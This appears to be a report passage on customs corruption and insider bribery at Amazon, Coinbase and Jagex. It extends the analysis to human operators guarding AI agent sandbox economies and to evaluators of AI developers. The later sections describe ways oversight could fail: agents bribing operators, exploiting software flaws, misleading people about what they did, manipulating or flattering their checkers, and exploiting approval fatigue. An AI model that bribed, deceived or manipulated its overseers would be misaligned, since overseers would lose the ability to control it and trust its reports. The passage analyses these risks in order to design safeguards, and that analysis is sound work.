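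Customs regained its powers in stages, so accounts differ on whether the episode lasted ten years or twelve. The government restored most of the powers in 1991, when the second SGS contract was expiring, but it kept pre-shipment inspection and a role for SGS in it. Some officials and politicians had lobbied to end that role, arguing that Indonesia should run its own customs, and some importers were also unhappy with SGS. In informal surveys, businesses overwhelmingly supported keeping SGS's role. Customs took back full authority over inspection in 1997.

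It promised to minimise corruption and introduced electronic communication between officials, importers and banks. The Jakarta Post's *Bold reform within customs and excise administration* (2019) judged reform over the next 20 years to have been sporadic, with the public still regarding the service as corrupt. By 2024 many people were accusing it of returning to its habits of the 1980s, according to the newspaper's *Accelerating, strengthening customs service digitization is urgent* (2024). These are newspaper opinions rather than measurements of bribery, but they are consistent over several years.

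In November 2025 President Prabowo Subianto threatened to hand inspection back to SGS because of smuggling and undervaluation. The finance minister asked for a year to fix the service and warned that its 16,000 employees' jobs were at risk, as The Jakarta Post's *Prabowo threatens to freeze customs as smuggling cases mount* (2025) reports. Such a collective threat may do little to deter an officer who expects to lose her job anyway because of her colleagues' conduct, and it might even lead her to take more bribes while she can.

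On 4 February 2026, Indonesia's anti-corruption commission detained 12 customs employees and five people from a logistics firm, PT Blueray Cargo, over alleged import bribery. The name of the head of customs later came up in court. The Jakarta Post's *Scandal closes in on Djaka, customs outsource gains traction* (2026) quotes the finance minister as saying that the case was at an early stage and that the government would not suspend the customs head without clearer evidence. If the allegations against the employees are true, the firm had many officials helping it. Whether that amounted to capture would depend on whether the firm could count on the same treatment from their replacements.

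### Foreign managers in Mozambique and the armed forces in Mexico

Mozambique kept its customs service but brought in foreigners to run it. Freight News' *British group to take over Moz Customs* (1997) reports that Crown Agents, a British organisation, had won a contract to rebuild a department described as utterly corrupt and inefficient. About 70 foreign officials were to improve the staff's work and raise revenue.

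Foreign managers have advantages in a captured service because they owe nothing to local politicians or brokers and can go home if someone threatens their careers. But they also leave eventually, and local officers who expect this have reason to wait. The reform clearly did not leave behind a service that refused bribes. In 2007, ten years after the contract, brokers were paying bribes on 80 percent of the import shipments that Sequeira tracked. Nobody had measured bribery in the same way in 1997, so the reform may still have reduced it, and revenue could have risen even with so many bribes.

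In July 2020 Mexican President Andrés Manuel López Obrador announced that soldiers and sailors would take over customs and ports to fight corruption and drug smuggling. The navy took charge of the seaports in 2021, and a new customs agency, with military officers in many of its posts, began work in January 2022. Customs revenue is a poor measure of the results, because in 2022 the government suspended most of its tax on fuel to hold down prices.

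In September 2025 the authorities announced the arrest of 14 people, including a vice-admiral and other naval personnel, in a fuel-smuggling investigation. The case began with the seizure in March of a tanker carrying about 10 million litres of diesel at the port of Tampico. Prosecutors allege that the network brought in fuel under false descriptions to avoid tax. The charges against a few officers do not prove their guilt or show that the whole navy is corrupt. If the allegations are true, though, smugglers corrupted naval officers as others had corrupted civilian ones. Military discipline may even make capture easier once a senior officer is involved, because subordinates are used to obeying orders and may be punished for refusing.

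The new staff in all three countries took over decisions that were worth as much to importers as before. The tax due on a tanker of diesel is the same whether a civilian or an admiral controls the port. Replacing staff breaks existing relationships between officers and importers, which may take years to rebuild, but it does not reduce what an importer would pay for a new relationship.

### Does only political will work?

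Reformers often respond to such failures by saying that only political will can defeat corruption in customs. The claim is difficult to test if one judges political will by results, since any leader who succeeds then counts as serious and any who fails does not. A fairer test is to look at what leaders risked or spent before anyone knew the outcome. The claim would be wrong if corruption fell when leaders had made little effort against it. A determined government's failure would not disprove the claim, but it would show that political will is not enough.

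Mozambique's tariff cut, the clearest counterexample, reduced bribery even though the government was only carrying out an old trade agreement. Signing and keeping to that agreement took some political will, but the cut did not require anyone to catch a corrupt officer or offend a powerful importer.

Guatemala is a partial counterexample. CICIG's outside investigators and local prosecutors exposed a network that reached the sitting president, even though he had good reason to want them to fail. But CICIG could work there only because an earlier government had let it in, and a later president ended its work by declining to renew its mandate.

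Performance contracts deter customs inspectors only if someone is willing to punish every breach. Cantens, Raballand and Bilangna credit the contracts with improving inspectors' conduct in Cameroon, but Madagascar's contracts lost much of their force after a change of government.

Indonesia and Mexico suggest that a determined leader is not enough. Suharto put 13,000 people out of work, and López Obrador staked the reputation of the armed forces on his reform. Both may have been unwilling to act against their own allies, but if that counts as a lack of "political will", the term has come to mean whatever a failed reform lacked. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that threatening officers with punishment works only if leaders keep carrying out the threat, including against people who helped them into office. Cutting a tariff, by contrast, can reduce bribery even if the government then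 loses interest, because officers have less to offer in return for a bribe.

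## Insiders bribed on digital platforms

Like customs officers, some employees of online marketplaces, currency exchanges and game companies make decisions or have access worth money to outsiders. If these employees also take bribes, gatekeeper bribery can occur without a physical border.

### Banned sellers on Amazon

Amazon suspends outside merchants on its website who break its rules. They can appeal, and Amazon's staff and contractors handle the appeals. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), a grand jury in Seattle charged six people with conspiring to bribe at least ten of these workers from 2017 onwards. In return, the workers allegedly approved some baseless appeals that they had helped write, and reinstated banned merchants and products, including dietary supplements that had prompted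 safety complaints and household electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bribes | Over $100,000 |
| Sales by merchants and products after reinstatement | Over $100 million |
| Profit on $100 million of sales, if merchants kept 10% | $10 million |
| Bribes as a share of that profit | About 1% |

The $100 million that prosecutors described as a competitive advantage is sales revenue, from which merchants had to cover the cost of their goods. If their margin was 10 percent, which is only an assumption, the bribes were an even smaller share of the gain than in Mozambique, where they averaged about 7 percent of the duty saved. The bargaining range was therefore wide here too. The comparison is rough because both totals are minimums and the bribes also bought other favours. Merchants presumably also paid more than $100,000, since consultants charged for arranging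 the bribes.

These consultants did much the same job as customs brokers. One defendant, Nishad Kunju, had taken bribes as a seller-support associate in Hyderabad, India, before he became a consultant and bribed his former colleagues. Many brokers at Toamasina had also worked in customs. Online filing in Durban and Colombia reduced contact between officials and traders, but a former employee like Kunju can restore that contact, even between people on different continents.

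Most of the bribes seem to have been collusive. A merchant with a flammable product had no right to sell it on Amazon, just as a smuggler at Champhai had no right to keep his goods. But the insiders also suspended competitors' accounts and passed on their sales data. The equivalent in customs would be an importer who pays an inspector to delay a rival's shipment of shoes. Sequeira and Djankov's two categories don't cover this case well, because the person who loses money is a competitor who took no part in the bribe.

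Several defendants later pleaded guilty, including Joseph Nilsen and Kristen Leccese, who also ran their own merchant accounts (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*). The IRS (2022), the US tax agency, reports that another consultant was sentenced to ten months in prison and fined $50,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* reports the sentence of a fourth defendant. Nilsen got 18 months. Of the ten or more insiders who took bribes, the indictment charged only Kunju.

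### Customer records at Coinbase

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' personal data. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report that tens of thousands of customers were affected. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the breach exposed no passwords, private keys or funds. The criminals wanted the data to trick customers into sending them money, presumably by posing as Coinbase staff.

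The criminals also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction, and promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked. Fortune (2025) reports that Coinbase expected repairs and reimbursements to cost between $180 million and $400 million. This early estimate covers the company's own costs, not the criminals' earnings or the size of the bribes.

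An agent who copied a customer's details was more like a dock worker in Antwerp who tells traffickers where to find a container than like a customs officer, because the customer made the transfer and the agent had no part in approving it. The result still resembled a bribed customs clearance in one respect, since the money left by the ordinary route with the account holder's authorisation. A company that supervises only the staff who approve transfers would miss this kind of bribery.

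Coinbase had caught some of the agents before the ransom demand arrived. Value the Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information and demanded $20 million ransom* cites a filing with US regulators in which the company said it had noticed agents "accessing data without business need" in previous months and had fired them. Firing those agents stopped them from copying more records but could not recover what they had already passed on. A customs service that dismisses an inspector can at least audit the importers she favoured.

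### Gold taken from RuneScape players

Old School RuneScape is an online game in which players earn gold pieces through tasks such as mining or woodcutting and spend them on equipment. Players can put real money into the game's economy but are not meant to take it out. The Court of Appeal's *R v Andrew Lakeman* (2026) explains that a player can buy a £6 bond from Jagex, the Cambridge company that runs the game, and trade it to other players for gold. The rules forbid selling gold for real money, but players do it through outside websites and chat groups. In 2018, the amount of gold a £6 bond would bring cost about £2.70 from these sellers, so buyers who broke the rules saved 55 percent.

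Jagex employed Andrew Lakeman, then known as Jed Sanderson, to develop new content for the game. Press reports called him a moderator, but the court says he had no authority over players' accounts. Prosecutors alleged that between March and July 2018 he got into 68 accounts, either by hacking or by using the credentials of colleagues who helped players recover lost passwords. He then allegedly moved about 705 billion gold pieces to buyers who paid him outside the game. Jagex valued the gold at £543,123 on the outside market, an average of about £8,000 per account. At the official bond price, it would have cost roughly £1.2 million.

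Lakeman eventually pleaded guilty. GamesRadar+'s *Court sentences disgraced Old School RuneScape dev who stole players' gold* reports that on 3 September 2026 he received a three-year suspended sentence and 150 hours of unpaid work. The case took so long partly because a judge had ruled that game gold was not property and so could not be stolen. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and the Supreme Court refused Lakeman permission to appeal, according to Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026).

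Lakeman stole from players and sold what he took, but nobody bribed him. The difference affects how a company might stop such conduct. A thief does not have to agree on a price with anyone or trust an accomplice to keep quiet, and he keeps all the proceeds. But the players Lakeman robbed could see that their gold was gone, whereas a collusive bribe at a port leaves nobody at the scene with a reason to complain. The comparable case in customs is the seized goods that went missing from warehouses in Mizoram.

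An insider with more access might avoid the thief's main weakness, which is that players notice when their gold is missing. Players' gold is stored as entries in a database on Jagex's servers, so someone able to alter the entries could create new gold for a paying customer without emptying anyone's account. Jagex could discover the fraud only by comparing the gold in players' accounts with the amount the game had issued. Lakeman's case did not involve creating gold.

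### How digital insiders compare with customs officers

| | Customs at Toamasina | Amazon | Coinbase | Jagex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value one person could affect | $17 million of tax a year per inspector | Around $10 million of sales per insider, if ten shared the work equally | Unknown share of tens of thousands of customer records | At least the £543,123 of gold taken |
| Pay | About $11,000 a year, plus bonuses | Not stated by prosecutors | Not stated in the announcement | £33,000 a year |
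| Records | Declarations, assigned inspectors and corrections | Appeals, some written with the help of those who approved them | Agents' access to customer data | Log-ins, office Wi-Fi and CCTV |
| Discovery | Researchers found brokers and inspectors paired too often | Federal investigation, supported by Amazon | Coinbase's own monitoring | Concerns from a support employee, then a search of the records |

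The first row mixes tax, sales, data and stolen goods, so it cannot rank the four jobs by temptation, but it does show that junior staff in a digital business can affect sums far larger than their pay. Lakeman gained over £300,000, about nine times the salary that the Employment Tribunals recorded when he challenged his dismissal. He was out of regular work for nearly 16 months afterwards, which cost him about £43,000 at his old salary. Even certain dismissal might not have deterred him, so Jagex could hardly have prevented the theft by raising his pay. Only a punishment beyond dismissal, or losing the money, could have left him worse off. TechSpot reports that detectives were still trying to recover the money after he was sentenced.

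Digital records seem to be better at exposing insiders who act outside their duties than those who perform their duties corruptly. A support agent normally opens a customer's file because the customer has asked for help, so a file opened without a request stands out. But reinstating merchants is part of an Amazon associate's job, and the record of a corrupt reinstatement contains an appeal and an approval. Her superior would have to judge the appeal again to learn that it was baseless. The customs inspector who accepts a declared value of $12 a pair for the shoes is protected in the same way.

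The timing of the cases weakly supports this explanation. Lakeman's thefts lasted about four months, while the Amazon scheme ran for over three years, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Amazon (2020) said it had supported a lengthy investigation, but the prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what started it. Lakeman's victims also had a reason to report him quickly, so the difference may have little to do with records.

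Good records can still leave doubt about who used an account. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr J Sanderson v Jagex Ltd* (2022), Jagex said that Sanderson's staff account had accessed every compromised account, but a table in evidence linked his accounts to only 15 of 69. He claimed that somebody else had used his login. To connect him to the thefts, Jagex matched a phone's movements between Wi-Fi points in its office with CCTV footage. The judge called the evidence inconclusive. She found the dismissal unfair, mainly because managers had received an email naming him as the likely suspect before they investigated. She later accepted that Jagex would have dismissed him anyway and awarded him £1,008. His guilty plea four years later resolved the doubt about who was responsible.

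It also matters who controls the records. Customs IT staff at Toamasina had manipulated the software that assigned inspectors, so managers there could not have relied on its records alone. Jagex was in a stronger position because its Wi-Fi and camera records were separate from the game's. A content developer would have found it hard to falsify all three, though a senior systems administrator might have managed it.

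### Cases that nobody found

These cases cannot show how common insider bribery is, because the public hears only about insiders who were caught. Suppose companies discover half of all cases and half of those become public. Three public cases would then imply about 12 in total. If companies discovered one case in 20 and one in ten of those became public, the same three would imply about 600. Computing a rate would also require knowing how many employees had similar access and took no bribes.

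Companies that discover bribed insiders do not always disclose it promptly. Coinbase had already fired agents when the attackers demanded a ransom, and it told the public within days of that demand. It may have learned only then how much data was missing. If the attackers had used the data without demanding a ransom, the public might have found out much later or not at all.

Victims may also fail to persuade anyone. PC Gamer's *Jagex moderator fired for stealing 45 billion coins from Old School Runescape* describes a player who reported the loss of gold that the prosecution valued at roughly £35,000. For about two months, other players suggested that he had secured his account badly or was lying. *Jagex fires RuneScape moderator for stealing player gold* (Kerr, 2018) reports that Jagex credited "rigorous routine system checks" when it announced the moderator's dismissal. In the tribunal's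 account, the support employee who raised concerns played a larger part. A company's public statement is therefore weak evidence of how well its monitoring works.

Thefts are probably overrepresented among the known cases compared with bribes for favourable decisions, which are less likely to produce a victim who complains. Monitoring may also look more effective than it is, because the cases it misses are less likely to become known. The known cases therefore don't show that digital insiders are easier to catch than customs officers, or that they take bribes less often.

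Customs researchers partly avoided this problem by starting from ordinary shipments and declarations instead of known cases. A marketplace could do the same with its appeals. If it assigned appeals to staff at random, it could test for suspicious pairings of consultants and employees, as Chalendard and colleagues did for brokers and inspectors. Outsiders could learn the result only if the company released the data.

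## Would the people who run AI agent sandboxes face the same incentives?

Insiders at Amazon, Coinbase and Jagex had power over markets where people trade. Some traders are now AI agents, which pursue goals with little step-by-step human direction. If these agents get a separate economy, someone will have to decide what may pass between it and the human economy. Whether that person would attract bribes, as customs officers do, depends on what the decision is worth, who could pay for it and what the person would lose by taking the money.

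### An economy for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in exchange for payment in a currency made for agents, which it spends on something its user cares about more. The paper defines a sandbox's permeability as the extent to which events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

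Tomašev and colleagues want some separation between the agent and human economies because agents act faster than people can supervise them. Many researchers blame automated trading programs for the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and a similar crash among agents could spread to the human economy. A separate currency would provide some insulation. But they point out that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless, because the winning assistant would still have to pay a real hotel. Owners might therefore exchange agent currency for ordinary money, and the researchers suggest that people may need to oversee these exchanges. In this report, a sandbox operator is a person with authority to approve, change or waive what crosses the boundary, and would be the nearest equivalent to a customs officer.

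In a later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call the underlying difficulty the leakage problem, meaning that every channel that makes the market useful can also let harm out. They propose that people verify agents' financial transactions and other outputs before these affect the real world. They also warn that whoever captured the market's central infrastructure could disable its safeguards, so its governors must be "accountable and incorruptible". Among the threats to human overseers, they mention manipulation, social engineering and too much information. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Germany's information security office, adds bribery, coercion and disgruntled insiders.

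### Who controls the exits today

AI agents already pay for things, mostly through the same institutions as people. In a note for the International Monetary Fund, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) describe card issuers' rules, sanctions screening and anti-money-laundering filters that apply whether a person or an agent starts the payment. Visa and Mastercard are developing ways to register agents and distinguish them from malicious bots.

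Other agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. According to Eco, a company that sells stablecoin services, merchants who receive the stablecoin USDC can exchange it for ordinary money through a regulated exchange, a payment processor or Circle, which issues it. The foundation behind the Stellar payment network also offers payouts in local currency through MoneyGram. Finance Magnates' *USD Stablecoins on Public Blockchains Are Major AML Concern, BIS Warns* reports a warning from the head of the Bank for International Settlements that stablecoins will attract illicit use unless authorities tighten checks where crypto platforms connect to the banking system.

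The sums are still small. KPMG's *The next era of payments* puts the total for x402, a standard that lets agents pay for online services, at $43.6 million in 161 million transactions by February 2026, or about 27 cents each. Volumes have since fallen considerably, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026). Even these figures may exaggerate genuine demand. *Tokenization Systems*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, describes one series of payments that came from just 35 buyers' wallets. The payments rose from about 3 million in March 2026 to 5 million in May, while a subsidy was available.

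### Five premises

The argument from customs to sandbox operators needs five things to be true at once:

1. Value inside the sandbox is worth more outside it.
2. Whether the value gets out depends on a person's judgement.
3. Somebody can offer that person a reward.
4. The reward is larger than what the person expects to lose by taking it.
5. The person's employer wants to keep the boundary.

All five seem to have held at Toamasina, although the fifth was doubtful for some of the managers. If it fails, an owner who wants his money out can simply ask the company to open the gate.

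### A price gap at the boundary

An importer bribes a customs officer because goods are worth more to him if he can bring them in without paying duty. Most agent payments today involve no such difference in value. A dollar stablecoin is worth about a dollar to both an agent and its owner, so the owner has little reason to bribe anyone to convert it, unless the money is illicit and he expects an honest check to block the conversion.

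A sandbox with its own restricted currency would be different. Suppose a credit buys 80 cents' worth of computing inside the sandbox, but an owner with an operator's permission can exchange it for a dollar. The permission is worth 20 cents a credit, and a tighter boundary between the sandbox and the outside economy would make it worth more. If anyone could exchange credits freely, competition would close the gap and nobody would pay for permission, much as Mozambican importers stopped paying officers to evade a tariff once it was removed. But free exchange would also remove the insulation that the separate currency was supposed to provide.

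Any comparison with customs is complicated by the fact that permeability, as Tomašev and colleagues note, is a collective property. It results from the choices of many people and firms, and none of them controls it alone. If one exchange refuses an owner's request, the owner may find another that lawfully accepts it, just as South African firms could use Durban when officers in Maputo demanded bribes. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without deliberate action, the agent economy will emerge by accident and be highly permeable. Such an economy would have no single gate and often no price gap, so the argument from customs would mostly fail. The argument applies much better to a sandbox that somebody designs with few exits.

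Extortion doesn't require a price gap. A sandbox operator who can delay a lawful payment could demand money to release it, as customs officers in Maputo did with South African cargo. Agents that trade at high speed might lose a lot from a short delay, and their owners would have as much reason to complain as honest importers do.

### What code leaves to people

Perhaps software could make every decision, leaving no official to bribe. *AgentCity* (2026) proposes an agent economy in which people write the basic rules and agents cannot change them. The rules would be public, and the same facts would always produce the same result, so an operator would have no exceptions to sell.

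Davidovic and Tourpe favour a similar design for payments, in which agents form plans and propose transactions but fixed rules authorise and settle them. Davidovic and Tourpe acknowledge that people still choose the rules, including the thresholds and the sanctions lists, and they want people to approve high-value or high-risk payments and to have a manual override. *AgentCity* prevents agents from rewriting the basic rules, but the people who write those rules keep their discretion.

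Automation would therefore reduce the number of people worth bribing and increase what each could sell. At Toamasina, staff who ran the software helped brokers get the inspectors they wanted. Albanian prosecutors allege that the agency behind the AI minister Diella rigged tenders. An engineer who sets a sandbox's exchange limit might affect more money in a minute than a clerk who approves exceptions does in a year. But a company can watch three engineers more closely than 300 clerks. Everyone can also see a change to a public rule, unlike a customs officer's decision to accept a low price for shoes.

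*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al.) would also leave some individual cases to people. AI overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, automated systems would place temporary holds, and human experts would review only the most complex, novel or important cases. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, cites an estimate that agents made 176 million blockchain payments, worth over $73 million in total, in the year to April 2026. If automated checks had passed one in 1,000 to a person who spent ten minutes on each, the work would have occupied roughly 16 full-time reviewers, which happens to be the average number of inspectors at Toamasina. The average payment was only about 41 cents, so few would have justified a ten-minute review. Reviewers would concentrate on the largest payments, where a bribe would be worth most.

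*AESP* (2026) describes a different design, in which agents trade at machine speed within limits set by their owner, who must approve anything beyond them. Nobody needs to bribe the owner, because the money is already his. But his approval protects only him. If releasing the money would harm other people, he has the same conflict of interest as an importer who approves his own customs declaration.

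### Who would offer the money

A bribe to a sandbox operator could come from the owner of an agent, from an outsider or from an agent itself.

Owners of AI agents are most like importers. An owner whose agents have earned credits that he cannot exchange would gain from a favourable decision, and so would the operator. The closest precedent is the bribery at Amazon on behalf of banned merchants. An operator could also favour an owner by certifying a dubious agent or lifting a suspension.

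An outsider owns nothing in the sandbox but may want information about its users or want to harm a competitor. The criminals who bribed Coinbase's support agents were outsiders in this sense. Both kinds of bribe have therefore occurred at digital businesses with human users, though those cases did not involve sandbox economies.

Bribes from agents are much more speculative. If the sandbox blocks an agent's goal and the agent has money, it might work out that paying an operator would help. In simulations by Vedanta and Kumaraguru, AI models did trade favours, but the officials were also AI models, so the results are weak evidence that an agent would approach a human employee and no evidence about whether the employee would accept.

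A sandbox employee would have good reason to hesitate before accepting a bribe from an AI agent. He could not easily tell whether the offer came from the agent, its owner or his own employer, which might send fake offers to test its staff. He would also have to trust an accomplice whose messages might all be recorded. Importers and customs officers trust each other partly because both can go to prison, which an agent cannot.

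However, an agent's owner can be punished. Tomašev and colleagues propose in *Distributional AGI Safety* that every agent have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner. Agents doing important work would also deposit a stake, which they would lose if they behaved maliciously. This resembles Becker and Stigler's proposal that enforcers post a bond, except that the agent posting it is in the position of the trader. A sandbox could also require bonds from its operators, who could afford them more easily on a technology salary than a customs recruit in Madagascar could.

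### An operator who can release $50 million a year

The fourth premise compares the reward with the risk. A hypothetical operator earns $150,000 and can release $50 million a year from a sandbox, more than all the x402 payments that KPMG counted.

| | Inspector at Toamasina | Hypothetical operator |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay | $11,000 | $150,000 |
| Value overseen in a year | $17 million of tax | $50 million of releases |
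| One percent of that value | $170,000 | $500,000 |
| One percent, in years of pay | 15 | 3.3 |
| Bribes, at 7% of the one percent | $11,900 | $35,000 |
| Bribes as a share of annual pay | 108% | 23% |

The operator would need to oversee about $232 million a year for one percent of it to equal as many of his salaries as the same share does for an inspector at Toamasina. On these figures, his temptation is weaker than the inspector's but still considerable.

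This comparison probably still overstates the operator's temptation. The $17 million at Toamasina is tax, and an importer who paid none of it would save the full amount. The owners already have the $50 million, so they gain only the difference between its value inside and outside the sandbox. If that gap is 20 percent, they gain $10 million, and one percent of that, $100,000, is less than the operator earns in a year. He would then have to oversee about $1.2 billion to match the temptation at Toamasina.

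A single large release could still be worth a bribe. If the operator's next best job pays $120,000, dismissal would cost him $30,000 a year, or $600,000 over 20 years. With a 2 percent chance of getting caught, he would want at least $12,000. If an owner has a 5 percent chance of exposure, and would then lose his gain and pay an equal fine, as in the earlier customs example, he would pay a bribe of up to 90 percent of his gain.

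With a 20 percent gap, the two could not agree on a bribe for any release below about $67,000. But on a $1 million release, the owner would gain $200,000 and could offer up to $180,000, more than the operator's annual salary. To deter that bribe, the employer would need a 30 percent chance of catching and dismissing him.

### Logs, joint approval and automatic limits

Digital businesses can make bribery harder in ways that a customs service cannot easily copy. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the wallets that Coinbase launched for AI agents in February 2026, which have spending caps, multi-party approval and detailed logs. These tools mainly restrain agents, unless the employer also applies them to its own staff, including those who can change the settings.

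In the example, a limit of $50,000 a year per owner would reduce the largest possible gain to $10,000, and the owner would pay at most $9,000 in bribes to get it. That is less than the operator would accept, so bribery would not be worthwhile. A customs service cannot limit each importer to small shipments without stopping much of its trade. A sandbox could impose a limit more easily if its agents mostly make tiny payments, but someone would presumably need authority to exempt large, legitimate businesses, and owners would then have a reason to bribe that person instead.

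Requiring two operators to approve a release raises the price of bribery. If each wants $12,000, the smallest release worth a bribe doubles to about $133,000. The briber may also encounter an honest operator. If four of 16 operators are corruptible, a random draw of two would pick a corruptible pair one time in 20. Random selection helps only if nobody can influence the draw, which customs in Madagascar found hard to guarantee.

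Requiring a stake from the owner lowers the bribe he will pay. He gains $20,000 from a release of $100,000. If he would lose both that gain and his stake when exposed, the stake would have to exceed $140,000 to bring his maximum bribe below $12,000. Few honest owners would tie up that much money for a release of $100,000, so raising the chance of detection looks more practical.

Logs, like the records at Amazon and Coinbase, would make a release that nobody had requested easier to detect than a corrupt approval, because a second person would have to judge the approved request again. That reviewer could have exactly the same information as the first, whereas a customs auditor often arrives after the goods have gone. An employer could therefore send a random sample of approved requests to a second operator without revealing the first decision, and look for operators who are unusually lenient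 with particular owners.

### When the employer profits from openness

Customs services exist partly to collect duty, so a bribed officer works against her employer. But a company that runs a sandbox may earn more when more value crosses the boundary. Davidovic and Tourpe report that OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products within a ChatGPT conversation, introduced a 4 percent fee on sales completed by agents in early 2026. At that rate, $50 million in sales would bring in $2 million. A company with this incentive might relax its rules because large customers asked, without anyone bribing its staff.

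Amazon's conduct suggests that the fifth premise can hold despite this objection. A marketplace profits from its merchants' sales, but Amazon still suspended merchants who broke its rules and helped prosecutors pursue the people who bribed its workers. Dangerous products and angry customers can cost a company more than it earns in commission. The objection is strongest where a leak harms people who are not customers, as it would if a crash in the agent economy spread to ordinary markets. The company running the sandbox would bear only part of the harm from a weak boundary while receiving all the fees.

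In such a case, honest operators would offer little protection, because the company's own rules would let the value through. This would resemble capture more than bribery, even if nobody had broken a law. *Distributional AGI Safety* includes "powerful human interests" among those who might capture a market's infrastructure, and the company that owns it is an obvious candidate.

### Agents that need no help

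An agent might also get past a boundary without a human accomplice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists ways agents can do damage, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, making unauthorised payments and publishing private data. It adds that agents can mislead people about what they have done.

An outsider who wants money from the sandbox may also find it easier to deceive an agent than to corrupt an employee. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues warn about "agent traps", websites or other content designed to make an agent reveal private information or spend its owner's money.

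An agent that exploits a software flaw is more like a smuggler who evades customs than an importer who bribes an inspector. Bribery is attractive only if it is easier than the alternatives, so corruptible operators are unlikely to be the weak point of a sandbox where software is easy to exploit or agents are easy to deceive.

The failures that companies disclose would be a poor guide to which problem is more common, since a malfunctioning agent is easier to notice than a bribed employee. Bribery could also account for a larger share of failures as developers improve their technical barriers, just as better security at European ports seems to have made traffickers rely more on insiders.

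### Influence without a bribe

A gatekeeper who makes the wrong decision without being paid is a bigger problem than one who wants a $12,000 bribe. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might manipulate the people who check its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or citations as a sign that an AI system's answer was accurate, and trusted flattering systems more.

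An agent that exploited such habits might talk an operator into approving a release. A good salary and the threat of dismissal would do little to prevent this, because an operator who believes a request is legitimate does not think he is risking his job. But the users in these studies were not guarding a boundary, and a trained operator who expects a second reviewer may be harder to persuade. An employer could also prevent most such conversations by having agents submit requests on a standard form, much as online filing in Durban reduced contact between brokers and customs officers.

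Inattention may be a more ordinary danger. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents wears down the skills needed to do it well. People who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading closely. They tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and they lose practice at the work, so they are least prepared when something unusual happens. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers supervising coding tools. Someone who approves payments might pay more attention because the stakes are more obvious, or less because the requests look alike.

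An owner does not need to bribe an operator who approves everything. Bad requests may get through because operators are tired, just as false declarations may get through customs because honest inspectors lack the time to challenge them. An employer that mistakes fatigue for corruption might raise pay or punish people without improving any decisions. Test requests that ought to fail would help it tell the two apart, because tired operators would approve bad requests from anyone, while a bribed operator would approve them mainly for particular owners.

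Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to keep them attentive, training them to recognise fatigue and slowing some decisions. Rotation might also make collusion harder, though in customs it may have encouraged extortion. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that delaying payments to wait for human approval can leave a firm short of cash when it needs it.

### Outside inspectors for AI developers

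Governments that distrusted their customs officers hired private firms to inspect goods, and outsiders could check AI companies in a similar way. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues call for several independent bodies with authority to monitor agent markets, investigate incidents and intervene. Outsiders have also begun to review developers' safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) mention that one of them led a review of a Google DeepMind safety case. They also note that attacks on the assurance system can create risk.

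Evaluators of AI developers would judge models and safety controls rather than individual payments, but their opinions could be worth even more. Suppose an evaluator who earns $200,000 a year can delay by a week a model that would bring in $10 billion a year. The delay would postpone about $190 million of revenue, and one percent of that is more than nine years of her pay. The company would lose much less than $190 million, because many customers would buy later, but it would still have a strong interest in her conclusion.

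An AI company might not need to bribe an evaluator if it could choose who evaluates its models. When factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors missed most violations. The reform there suggests that a regulator or common fund should assign and pay AI evaluators, and that other evaluators should repeat some of their tests. Repeating a test should be easier for an AI model than for a customs shipment, since a second team can examine an identical copy of the model.

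Tomašev and colleagues discuss a market in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify that agents and their developers meet public safety goals. This competition should reward accuracy if the public authority chooses the auditor, but it could reward leniency if the developer does. If few firms were qualified, a government that relied on one could not easily dismiss it, as some countries found with pre-shipment inspection.

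An inspection report is also useful only if someone acts on it. Pre-shipment inspection reports could expose missing duty only where somebody compared them with what customs had collected. An AI evaluator who reports only to the company's management has little influence if management wants to release the model. She would have more if a regulator received the same report at the same time and could delay the release.

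An evaluator could also work inside the company, where she would have better access to its systems and staff than a visiting auditor has. But she would spend every day with people whose work she judges, and might hope for a job with them later. Brokers and customs inspectors at Toamasina had similar ties. A waiting period before she could join a company she had assessed would reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It would also limit her job options, so whoever hires her as an evaluator would probably have to pay her more.
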